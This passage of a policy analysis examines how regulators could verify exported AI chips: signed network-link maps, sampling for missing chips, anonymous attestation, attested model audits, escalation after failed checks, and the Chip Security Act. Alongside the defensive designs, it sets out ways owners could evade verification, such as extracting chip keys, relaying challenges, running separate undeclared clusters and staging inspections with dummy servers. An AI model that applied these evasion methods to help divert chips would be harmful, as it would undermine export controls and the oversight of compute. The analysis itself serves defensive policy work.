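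In a data center, the speed of these schemes probably doesn't justify the extra trust they require. Unlike small sensors, which have slow processors and radios, GPU servers have fast networks and can all collect reports at once. At the speed that *EnclaveX* measured, a server could attest eight GPUs one after another in about 9 seconds. A thousand servers working in parallel would take little longer if the verifier could handle the load. A regulator can therefore require a separate signature from every chip without causing long delays.

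### Rebuilding the network from signed links

The regulator could map a cluster by having the device at each end of a link sign the identity of the device at the other end.

1. The regulator sends the same nonce to every declared device.
2. Each device authenticates its neighbor over every active port. The device's own firmware does this, because the owner controls the host's software.
3. Each device signs the nonce together with a list of its ports and the neighbor on each one.
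4. The regulator draws a link wherever two devices name each other, and investigates any link that only one of them reports.

Suppose a license lets an owner connect GPUs only in pairs. The owner declares four GPUs, with A connected to B and C connected to D, but secretly adds a cable between B and C.

| GPU | Declared neighbors | Neighbors in the signed report |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B |
| B | A | A and C |
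| C | D | B and D |
| D | C | C |

Every GPU would pass an ordinary check of its identity and firmware, but the rebuilt map shows a single group of four, A–B–C–D, which the license does not allow.

If the owner extracted B's key and signed a false report that left out C, the regulator would still see the link in C's report. The owner would need the keys of both B and C to hide it. A link to an undeclared GPU is easier to hide. If the owner connected a fifth GPU, E, to D, only D's report would show the link, because the regulator would not know to ask E for a report. The owner would then need only D's key to hide the link.

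As with a relay between single chips, a device between two GPUs could forward their messages and make an indirect link look direct. Encrypting the link with keys agreed during authentication would at least prevent that device from reading the traffic or adding its own messages.

Real clusters are harder to map than this example because most GPUs connect through switches. The switches must therefore also sign lists of their neighbors, a feature that NVIDIA's description of the GB200 switch tray does not include. Adding it would require at least new firmware. A large cluster may also contain Ethernet switches from companies that offer no attestation. The safest assumption is that such a switch connects everything plugged into it. If all 125 servers were plugged into the same switch, the regulator would count them as a single cluster of 1,000 GPUs.

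That rule would catch nearly every data center, since almost all servers have some network connection. The speed of the connection therefore also matters. An H100's NVLink connections are about seven times as fast as its link toward the wider network. A map that showed only NVLink would omit the slower route, which developers routinely use to train models across many servers.

One solution is to limit the speed of that route instead of tracing every cable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosures that protect an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The limit is meant to prevent theft, but the standard warns that it might also make training across several sites infeasible. A treaty could use that side effect to keep declared clusters separate. Inspectors would have to seal the limiting device and check that no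 cable bypassed it.

The map also describes only one moment. Moving cables by hand takes time, but an owner could change a switch's settings almost instantly before and after the check. Each device could count how often its links change and include the count in its signed report. An unexpected increase would give the regulator a reason to ask for the switch's records, though it would not prove that the owner had cheated.

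### Absent chips and undeclared chips

Requesting a signature from every declared chip is cheap, but opening servers and tracing cables is not, so an inspector might check only a random sample. If a fraction f of the declared chips is absent, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are absent, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This formula does not depend on cluster size, so a sample of 300 is enough for 10,000 chips or 100,000. The odds are slightly better in a small cluster because the inspector never picks the same chip twice. If 10 of the 1,000 exported H100s were absent, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 97% of the time.

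| Share of declared chips absent | Number absent in a cluster of 100,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

Estimating how many chips are absent takes a much larger sample. Asokan and colleagues calculate that for swarms of more than 100,000 devices, the verifier would have to check about 9% of them, or roughly 9,000, to reach a 95% confidence level with a confidence interval of 1%. The regulator would want such an estimate if some chips were offline for legitimate reasons at any given time, because a single absent chip would then be weak evidence of cheating.

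The owner must not know in advance which chips will be sampled, or it could borrow chips to replace any that are missing. An inspector should therefore choose the chips on arrival and check them before anyone has time to bring in others.

Sampling declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones. If the owner has 200 undeclared H100s, the regulator could check all 1,000 declared chips, find no problems and still not know about the other 200. SEDA has the same limitation because its verifier compares the totals with a number it already has, which must come from a source other than the chips' reports.

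A regulator can start looking for undeclared chips in sales records. Suppose NVIDIA's records show 1,240 H100s going to the owner and its suppliers. If the owner has declared 1,000 and can prove that it returned 40, the regulator can ask about the other 200. This fails if the owner bought chips through a shell company the regulator doesn't know about. A treaty that covered every chip a manufacturer had made would also need very accurate records. If the manufacturer had sold a million chips, a 1% error would be 10,000 chips, or ten times the shipment in the export example.

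Electricity use can reveal chips that are missing from the sales records, but only roughly. If the regulator could predict the consumption of the 1,000 declared chips only to within 10%, up to 100 undeclared ones could go unnoticed. Power readings would also miss chips at another site.

An inspector can find undeclared chips by sampling server slots in the building rather than entries on the list. The inspector would choose slots at random, ask the chip in each one to sign a nonce, and check whether its identity is on the list. If 200 of the 1,200 chips in the building were undeclared, checking 17 at random would find at least one with about 95% probability. But the inspector would need access to every room, and a determined owner would more likely keep the undeclared chips in a different building.

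Signed links make it harder to use undeclared chips alongside declared ones, because a declared chip's report would name any undeclared chip connected to it. An owner could avoid this by building a separate cluster of undeclared chips. No declared chip's report would name them, so the regulator would have to find the cluster through sales records, electricity use or a tip from someone who worked there.

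## Proving compliance without revealing business secrets

A regulator that mapped every link in a cluster would also learn how the owner designs clusters, which many companies treat as a trade secret. The plain reports from the 1,000 exported H100s identify each chip and its firmware version. Someone who collected even these reports for a year could match the chips with a supplier's or another agency's records, see how fast the owner was adding more, and work out which published flaws an attacker could still use. Location checks would also reveal the owner's sites, and activity figures would reveal the timing of its large training runs.

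How much secrecy matters depends on who reads the reports. An export regulator already knows the buyer, the number of chips and the licensed site from the license application, so the owner's main worry is leaks. A rival state checking a treaty would learn most of this for the first time.

### Proving membership in a group

Direct anonymous attestation, which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen introduced in 2004, gives each chip its own secret but hides which chip is answering. The Trusted Computing Group adopted it for the TPM. Giving every chip the same key would be the simplest way to hide which chip is answering, but Camenisch (2007) points out in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that once someone extracts that key from one chip and publishes it, verifiers can no longer tell real chips from fake ones.

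1. The chip generates a secret number, f. An issuer checks that the chip is genuine and signs a certificate for f without seeing f.
2. When a verifier sends a request, the chip proves that it knows a secret for which it has a valid certificate. It reveals neither the secret nor the certificate.
3. The verifier learns that a certified chip signed the answer, but not which one.

The second step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One building block is Schnorr's protocol. Everyone knows g and y = g^x, where the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Calculating y from x is easy, but with large enough numbers nobody knows a practical way to calculate x from y. To prove knowledge of x, the prover picks a random number r and sends t = g^r. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, and the prover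 answers with s = r − cx. The verifier then checks that

t = g^s × y^c

This holds because g^(r − cx) × g^(cx) = g^r. For example, if the prime is 23, g = 2 and x = 7, then y = 13. If r = 5, then t = 9. If c = 3, then s = 5 − 21 = −16, which is equivalent to 6 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23. The verifier calculates 2^6 × 13^3, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 9, which matches t. The random r hides x. A prover who didn't know x could prepare for only one challenge, so with k-bit challenges the chance of cheating successfully is 2^−k.

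The issuer decides which chips belong to the group. If it certified every genuine NVIDIA GPU, the data center could answer with H100s bought elsewhere, which is the weakness Parno identified. In the export example, the issuer should certify only the 1,000 licensed chips, once each, before they ship. The regulator would then know that one of the 1,000 had answered, but not which one.

The TPM's host computer does part of the calculation. It can't produce a valid answer without the TPM, but it could destroy the anonymity by attaching a label to each message. This matters little in the export example, because the host belongs to the owner, who wants the privacy. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, found a more serious weakness in the original scheme, which corrupt administrators could exploit to violate users' privacy, and proposed a fix.

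Later versions also need less computation. The scheme in *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources* (Brickell and Li, 2010) is about five times as efficient for the TPM as an earlier one. Standardizing DAA for remote attestation in general has been slow. A draft by Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026), *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, reached its working group's last call for comments but expired in September 2026. NVIDIA's GPUs sign with individually certified keys, so an H100 would need at least new firmware to use DAA.

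### Counting chips without naming them

With full anonymity, the regulator couldn't count the chips, because one chip could answer 1,000 times. Direct anonymous attestation solves this with a second value that the chip sends with its proof:

pseudonym = base^f

The chip also proves that it used its certified secret f. If it picks a new random base each time, nobody can link its answers. If the verifier fixes the base, the chip always produces the same pseudonym for that base. Camenisch suggests deriving the base from the verifier's name and changing it from time to time. A regulator could use a hash of its own name and the current quarter. Here are two chips with the prime 23 again:

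| Chip | Pseudonym in the first quarter (base 3) | Pseudonym in the second quarter (base 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A, with secret 3 | 4 | 18 |
| B, with secret 7 | 2 | 8 |

If chip A answers twice in the first quarter, the regulator sees the number 4 twice and counts one chip. If the regulator receives 1,000 valid answers with 1,000 different pseudonyms, it knows that 1,000 certified chips answered. With realistically large numbers in place of 4 and 18, it could not tell that both came from the same chip. Another regulator would use a different base, so the two regulators could not match their records.

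The base should not change too often. If it changed every day, two data centers could share a chip and count it at one site on Monday and at the other on Tuesday. With a quarterly base, the same pseudonym would appear in both counts.

Pseudonyms also make spot checks harder. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 chips are away on loan and the regulator asks for 100 reports. If it can choose which chips must report, it has about a 65% chance of picking at least one that is absent. Otherwise, the owner will send reports from 100 of the 990 chips still there. The regulator could instead collect all 1,000 pseudonyms at the start of the quarter, then request reports from particular ones at random times, using each pseudonym as the chip's name until the quarter ends.

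### Revoking an anonymous key

Ellison and Farrell (2006) observed in *Anonymous Revocable Attestation* that conventional techniques can easily provide anonymity or revocation, but not both. An issuer revokes an ordinary key by putting its certificate on a list. In direct anonymous attestation, the verifier never sees the certificate, so it can't look it up on such a list.

If someone publishes a chip's secret f, the verifier can calculate base^f and reject that pseudonym. But anyone else can then calculate the chip's pseudonyms for earlier quarters and identify its old reports. If several machines use a stolen secret that nobody has published, the verifier will see the same pseudonym too often. A smuggler who uses such a secret only once per check will escape both tests, but ordinary revocation would not catch them either.

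Anonymity is more of an obstacle when the regulator suspects a chip but doesn't know its secret, perhaps because the chip replied too late to a timed challenge. The regulator can block the chip's pseudonym, but the chip will have a new one next quarter. Every chip could be required to prove, again in zero knowledge, that its secret did not produce any blocked pseudonym, though each blocked pseudonym adds work to the proof. The regulator could also send an inspector before the quarter ends, while the pseudonym still identifies the chip.

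### Hiding the firmware version

A pseudonym offers little protection if other details in the report identify the chip. If only one of the 1,000 chips runs an old driver, the regulator can track that chip from quarter to quarter by the driver's version number.

Property-based attestation hides such details. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed it in 2004 in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms: Caring about Properties, Not Mechanisms*. Bechtold's *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005) describes the method as translating the properties a verifier demands into specific configurations, and vice versa.

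Suppose a regulator requires firmware with no known serious flaws. A certifier examines the available releases, finds that three qualify, and signs a list of their hashes. The chip, or someone acting for it, then proves that its measurement is on the list without revealing which entry it matches. An attacker who stole the report would not know which of the three releases to study. If researchers later found a flaw in one of them, the certifier would remove it from the list, and owners running that release would have to update. The protection depends on the length of the list, since a list with only one release would reveal which firmware the chip runs.

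### Zero-knowledge proofs about an ordinary report

Zero-knowledge proofs could also hide the contents of the reports that H100s already sign. The chip would produce its usual report, and the owner would keep it private but prove this statement about it:

*This report contains the regulator's nonce, has a valid signature under NVIDIA's root certificate, comes from one of the 1,000 enrolled chips, and lists approved firmware.*

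To count chips, the regulator again needs a pseudonym for each one. The owner could choose a random number for each chip at enrollment and register a hash of that number together with the chip's key. The pseudonym would be a hash of the random number, the regulator's name and the quarter. The proof would show that the number matched the registered hash, so the owner could not invent a second pseudonym for the same chip. If the pseudonym were instead a hash of the chip's public key and the quarter, the regulator could identify the chip by calculating the same hash for all 1,000 keys on its list.

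This would need no change to the chips, but no published work seems to build or time such a proof for a GPU report. Larger proofs require a lot of computation. Gloria Z writes that proving which model produced an output slows the model by several orders of magnitude. *PAL\*M* cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to verify one training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical for compiling or testing software, because the computation required grows with the complexity of the check.

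Checking a GPU report is a far smaller task, with a few signatures and 64 measurements, so these examples are a poor guide to how long a proof would take. Even if each proof took a minute, one computer could process 1,000 reports in about 17 hours, which is fast enough for a quarterly count.

### An intermediary that releases only the result

Someone both sides trust could instead read the full reports and release only a yes or no. The Trusted Computing Group first planned something similar for the TPM, called a privacy certification authority. It would know every TPM's permanent key and certify a temporary key for each TPM to show to verifiers. The authority could easily revoke a stolen key by removing it from its list. Camenisch points out that the authority has to be available for every transaction, yet as secure as one that normally works offline, and that TPMs lose their anonymity if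 it shares its records with the verifier.

An intermediary is the most practical choice for export controls. An independent verifier could collect the H100s' reports with NVIDIA's existing tools and tell BIS only that all 1,000 chips had responded and were running approved firmware. If a chip went missing, the verifier would know which one.

Rival states would struggle to agree on an intermediary, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* assigns that role to the guarantee processor beside each AI chip.

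With either kind of intermediary, a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal an exact number. If a treaty partner could ask whether a country had fewer than N chips for any N it chose, it could halve the range of possible counts with each question. Twenty answers could identify any number up to about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance.

| Technique | What it hides from the regulator | Whom the regulator must also trust | Use on H100s already abroad |
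|---|---|---|---|
| Direct anonymous attestation | Which chip answered | The issuer of the group's certificates | Only with new firmware, if the hardware allows it |
| Property-based attestation | Which approved release the chip runs | The certifier of the releases | Through an intermediary or a zero-knowledge proof |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a report | Everything outside the agreed statement | The designers of the proof system | Possible in principle, but untested |
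| Intermediary | Everything except the result | The intermediary | Yes |

### Proving that a chip is in a permitted area

The guarantee processor could also keep a chip's position private by signing only a statement that the chip is in a permitted area, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes.

Suppose a license allows the chips anywhere in a group of countries, and one landmark is 400 kilometers from the nearest outside border. A reply over fiber within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometers of the landmark, and therefore inside the permitted area. The processor would not have to disclose which landmark it used or how long the reply took. The regulator would learn very little about where the chip was if there were 30 landmarks spread across the area, but almost as much as from an ordinary location check if there were only one.

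The landmark's operator would still see the network address that contacted it, which may reveal the site. The operator should therefore be independent of the regulator. Nobody appears to have tested any of this on an AI chip.

### Attesting a model's test results

Some treaties might require proof about a model, such as a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. The developer would not want to reveal the model, and the auditor would not want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to keep both secret:

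1. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation of a protected environment.
2. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test.
3. The environment runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test. It publishes this statement in a transparency log.
4. When people use the model later, another protected environment attests that their answers come from the model with that hash.

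Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their protected environment had no access to a GPU, which made it very slow. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected environment on a main processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
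| Same number of processor cores, unprotected | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Unprotected GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The protected environment cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but this matches the processor without protection. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, since protection alone reduced the speed by only about 10%. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost as little as 5 times as much as ordinary GPU use.

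*PAL\*M* suggests that even this estimate was too pessimistic. Its prototype combines a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor with an H100. It hashes the inputs and outputs of a task, such as a model, a dataset and a test score, and includes the hashes in a signed report along with the GPU's attestation. Running one of the same tests on the uncompressed Llama model took 7.93 minutes with these extra steps and 7.73 minutes without them. Both times include the overhead of confidential computing.

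The extra cost depends on how much other work the task involves:

| Task | Extra time in *PAL\*M*'s measurements |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model | Up to about 2% |
| A chat session of 50 prompts | 4% to 13% |
| Preparing or analyzing a dataset stored on disk | 60% to 74% |
| A single prompt | 84% to 198% |

Attesting a single prompt is slow because the system has to hash the entire model first. For the Llama model, this took about 27 seconds regardless of whether the system then ran one prompt or 50. Datasets on disk are slow because training often reads records in random order. The system therefore hashes each record with its position and multiplies the results, which gives the same product in any order but takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record. Producing the signed reports took only about a second.

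These overheads look acceptable for a treaty that requires one attested test of each finished model. But because *PAL\*M* excludes physical attacks from its threat model, its reports would not convince a regulator who distrusts the machine's owner.

### Whether these methods only move the trust

A regulator who accepts a statement such as "this firmware has no known serious flaws" has to trust whoever certified it. *PAL\*M* has the same limitation, because its verifier gets the reference values for a property from a trusted authority. According to Imamura, a traditional certificate of this kind proves only that the certifier signed it, not that anyone inspected the code.

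Imamura's answer is to replace the certifier with a program that anyone can inspect. Applied to NVIDIA's secret firmware, it would work as follows:

1. NVIDIA compiles the source code inside a protected environment, which signs a statement linking the hash of the source code to the hash of the finished firmware.
2. A second protected environment runs agreed tests on the source code and signs a statement linking the same source hash to the results.
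3. The chip reports the hash of the firmware it is running.
4. The regulator checks that the chip's hash matches the first statement, and that both statements refer to the same source code and build settings.

The regulator would then know, without seeing the source code, that the chip's firmware came from code that had produced those test results. The programs that compile and test the code must be public, or the regulator would have to trust their authors. NVIDIA could also run many tests and show only the favorable results, so the regulator should specify the tests beforehand.

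The regulator would still have to trust the tests and the hardware that ran them. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, so Imamura wants a neutral party to host both environments and suggests a cloud company. A cloud company may be neutral enough for most disputes between a software developer and a customer, but it is a less convincing choice here because the large ones buy NVIDIA's chips, and a Chinese treaty partner would not regard an American one as neutral.

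So far, Imamura's prototype has run a security scanner on a Python script inside a protected environment and produced a signed result. GPU firmware would be a much harder test. NVIDIA could try the method on one H100 firmware release that a laboratory is already reviewing, and the laboratory could then report which flaws the automated tests missed.

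## What to do when an attestation is missing, fails or looks wrong

Some of the 1,000 exported H100s will eventually fail to produce a satisfactory attestation, even if the owner is honest. The regulator may receive nothing, a report that fails a check, or a report that passes every check but doesn't match what the regulator knows about the chip.

| What the regulator sees | Innocent causes | Culpable causes |
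|---|---|---|
| No answer | A power or network outage; a broken chip awaiting replacement; servers still in boxes; a site without internet access | The owner sold the chip illegally, moved it or blocked its replies |
| A failed check | A late firmware update; a repair that changed the measurements; a nonce that expired while the verifier was slow | Altered firmware; debugging switched on; a stolen key that NVIDIA has revoked |
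| A valid but odd report, such as a much slower reply than usual | Rerouted network traffic; a legal move or resale that nobody recorded; a faulty landmark server | A relay to another country; a copied key |

A failed check is usually the easiest to resolve, because the original report shows which measurement differs from the reference value. If 300 chips at one site all fail the same way the day after the regulator raises its minimum firmware version, the owner is probably late with an update. A single chip that fails differently from its neighbors deserves a closer look.

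If two sites 3,000 kilometers apart respond with the same identity key within a minute of each other, somebody has probably copied the key or is forwarding requests. This pattern has almost no innocent explanation, so the regulator should inspect both sites without first asking the operators to explain it.

A missing attestation is the hardest problem to interpret. A license should name any offline site in advance and set dates for its reports, so that an owner can't wait until the chips stop responding to claim that they are at an offline site.

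### How long to wait

Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips every day. Smugglers have taken 200 of them, which never respond, and each of the other 99,800 misses 0.1% of its checks. (This rate is invented, but it is about twice the rate of interruptions that Meta recorded while training Llama 3.) On a typical day, about 100 of the chips that were not smuggled also fail to respond, so about a third of the alarms are false.

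If one missed check doesn't make the next more likely, the expected number of honest chips that miss k checks in a row is

99,800 × 0.001^k

| Days of silence before an alarm | Honest chips | Diverted chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 200 |

Waiting one more day would remove nearly all false alarms if each day's failures were independent, but it removes fewer in practice because a chip that breaks on Monday is usually still broken on Tuesday. Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

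If 0.45% of chips needed replacing each year, owners of 100,000 chips would replace about 450. If each replacement took 14 days, then at any time about 14 broken chips would have been silent for more than three days. Broken chips would be a small share of the chips silent that long if smugglers had diverted 200, but about 14 of 16 if smugglers had diverted only two.

The regulator must also remove each broken chip from its list and enroll the replacement. Otherwise, after a year the list would contain 450 broken chips that can no longer attest, more than twice the number of diverted chips.

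A dishonest owner could report a diverted chip as broken. An owner of 1,000 chips would expect to replace four or five a year. If failures were independent, 14 or more failures would happen by chance in only about one year in 4,000. A bad batch or a cooling fault could also explain 14 failures, so that many would be a reason to question the owner but not enough to accuse it. The owner should have to keep the broken chips for inspection.

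Outages that affect a whole site are a bigger problem for the calculation. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, and honest chips go silent only when their whole site goes offline for three days. The average could still be 100 silent honest chips a day, but on most days there would be none. About 12 times a year, 1,000 honest chips would all miss three checks in a row, which should almost never happen according to the formula. Waiting three days would not remove these alarms. The regulator should open one case for the site instead of 1,000 cases for its chips.

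However, the regulator shouldn't assume that the cause is innocent. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) describes a data center in Singapore that passed an inspection by NVIDIA and was empty when the inspectors came back a week or two later. A real outage can also hide the removal of a few chips. The regulator could ask the site's network provider to confirm the outage and, once the site is back online, check every chip instead of a sample.

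Foster's design for location checks could shorten the gap. A trusted device inside the data center would query each GPU in turn and accept only replies that arrive within 10 microseconds, which puts the GPU within about a mile of the device. If the device also kept a signed log, which Foster did not propose, it could continue the checks while the site's outside connection was down, but it would not help in a power cut.

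### From a second request to an inspection

Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering methods because each one can probably be evaded. Timed replies would run continuously, video would provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would visit only when exports were high-risk or something looked wrong. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the agency's resource gap.

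For a chip that is silent or looks odd, the steps could be as follows.

1. The verifier's software sends a new challenge within minutes, preferably through a different landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who controls a landmark can falsify its timings, so a second landmark also tests the first.
2. The owner explains what happened and supplies evidence, such as a repair record. A few days should be enough for a single chip, and less for a site that has gone completely silent.
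3. An auditor directs a live video tour. Staff hold up a code that the auditor has just given them, open the racks the auditor picks and show serial numbers. The unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or AI-generated video.
4. The regulator demands the chip itself or sends an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship a requested chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established shipping company.
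5. If the owner can't account for the chips, the regulator stops further shipments and considers penalties.

BIS could replace some visits by asking owners to send chips in for examination. It could lend the owner a spare in the meantime, and data centers already have routines for swapping GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing the chips at random, but requesting 300 of the 100,000 chips this way would have only a 45% chance of including any of the 200 diverted ones. BIS would find those much faster by requesting chips that had sent no attestation for three days. An owner given 48 hours might still have time to fly one chip back from a neighboring country, so each request should name many chips.

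CSET considers timed replies more robust than video or mailed-in chips, and would use physical inspections to investigate leads. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective and mailing in chips as highly effective. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because a method too slow for monitoring every chip can still help settle a case involving 20 of them.

The last step depends on the law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and server makers are generally not responsible for what happens to chips after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the buyer intends to divert them. However, warning signs create a duty to inquire, and exporters are not allowed to avoid learning about them. Unexplained missing attestations from a customer's last shipment could plausibly count as a warning sign before the next one. If so, they would give exporters a legal reason to stop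 selling to that customer, even without proof of diversion. BIS can also fine foreign resellers, but arresting them requires a criminal case and usually extradition.

### The follow-up can be faked too

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives more detail on the dummy-server allegations. The servers came from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. Its auditors saw replicas in a rented warehouse in August 2025, and some of these allegedly reappeared when the Commerce Department inspected.

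*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates that second inspection to December 2025. The manufacturer's compliance team had earlier been concerned enough to pause shipments and order audits. Two defendants, both senior employees, allegedly worked to end the pause. The indictment also alleges that one of them arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

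These remain allegations, except for what one defendant admitted in pleading guilty. Supermicro is not a defendant, as its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) points out, and its chief executive says the defendants deceived the company.

If the allegations are true, the conspirators corrupted the owner's explanation, the choice of auditor and the inspection itself, so a regulator that escalated from one to the next would have been misled each time. The regulator should therefore choose the auditor. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors compare the people they meet with a list submitted beforehand, check labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. Under their proposal, inspectors would use serial numbers only as a first screen, then have a powered-on chip sign a message as confirmation.

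Attestation alone might not have exposed the scheme, because the servers were supposedly boxed up in storage, where they couldn't respond to an attestation request. An inspector would have had to pick some boxes and have the servers set up and switched on. A deadline for each chip's first response would also have helped, since the buyer couldn't then have kept everything in storage indefinitely.

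The follow-up also has to be quick. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The August audit came about three months later, and the Commerce Department's inspection about seven months later.

### Who should know where each chip belongs

CSET concludes that location checks would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also says the checks have significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention. The value of a lead depends on the investigation that follows. In the example above, a regulator that could investigate only 20 cases a year would learn little from a list of 200.

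Many leads would be useless if nobody knew where the chips were supposed to be. Suppose NVIDIA sells a chip to a distributor, which sells it to a cloud company in Malaysia. That company then legally resells it to a cloud company in Thailand. The chip's reply from Thailand is valid but looks wrong to anyone who has only the record of the first sale. If the chip later stops replying, each seller can say it was no longer responsible for the chip.

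CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, checking that it is there and reporting any discrepancy, even if the chip changes hands several times. That body would then record legal resales before they caused an alarm, so that only unrecorded ones would show up as discrepancies.

BIS does not have such a record now. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's license and export filings show what a buyer has received over time, not what is in the building today. Some approved data centers already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and BIS could require the same of other buyers. Covering sales between foreign companies would be harder because those companies and their governments would have to cooperate.

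Under CSET's proposal, companies would first try their preferred verification methods. After a testing period, BIS could either mandate the best ones or leave the choice open. This would help with the false-alarm problem if companies had to publish how often compliant chips failed verification.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the quoted text is clear about the duties:

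- Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Department must start requiring a mechanism that can reveal diversion. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits.
- Within the same year, Commerce must issue a rule on reporting failures and tampering to BIS.
- Commerce has two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them if it chooses.
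- Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but does not have to. CSET's proposal would need such a record, whoever kept it.

Under the original 2025 bill, exporters would have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The committee's version instead requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after allowing "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. A chip that sends no attestation could thus be reportable even without evidence of smuggling.

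Commerce would have to define "reasonable time", and its definition would largely determine the number of false alarms. If companies had to report every missed daily check, the 99,800 honest chips in the example would generate about 36,000 reports a year. With a three-day allowance, most reports would concern broken chips and site outages. Commerce could set separate limits for the two, such as two weeks for one broken chip but only a day or two for a site that stops reporting, where a delay could let thousands of chips disappear.

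Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. Commerce could require both in its rules.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause from a text that predates the committee's version. The clause says the act may not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The fund calls this a prohibition, but the quoted words only say that the act doesn't require such mechanisms. Companies worried about a later mandate should check whether the final text includes this clause or a stronger one.

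As of December 5, 2026, the act is not law. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version of the bill that the full House passed with the one that the Senate Armed Services Committee passed. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

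Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that they expected to release the text within days. Both chambers must still pass the final bill, and the president must sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good. But negotiators dropped a different chip measure from the previous year's bill after NVIDIA lobbied against it with White House support. If the act becomes law this month, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030.

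### Inquiry or a chip that won't start

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports an approach in which a failed check leads only to an inquiry, and the chip keeps working. This limits the harm from a false alarm, but a smuggled chip also remains fully useful to whoever has it.

Foster wants chips to need a license that expires. In the version he described in 2025, the owner would renew it about every six months. The chip would check a trusted timer each time it started and refuse to run if the license had expired. According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring a valid license before an advanced GPU could connect.

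A six-month license would stop far fewer chips belonging to honest owners than a rule that shut down every chip that missed a daily check. An owner could start trying to renew a month early, so a three-day outage would not matter. But a stolen chip would also keep working for longer. If it were stolen at a random point in its license period, it would have three months left on average, and it could run longer if nobody restarted it. Still, a buyer would pay much less for a chip that might stop working within months than for one that would run for years.

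Foster's plan requires much more secure chips than an inquiry does. Foster acknowledges that it works only if no owner can bypass secure boot or reinstall old firmware, and found NVIDIA's public documents ambiguous about whether a debugging mode can bypass secure boot. A smuggler who has the chip would have a strong reason to look for a way around the check. Succeeding would restore the chip's full value under Foster's plan, whereas a regulator relying on an inquiry would lose a lead.

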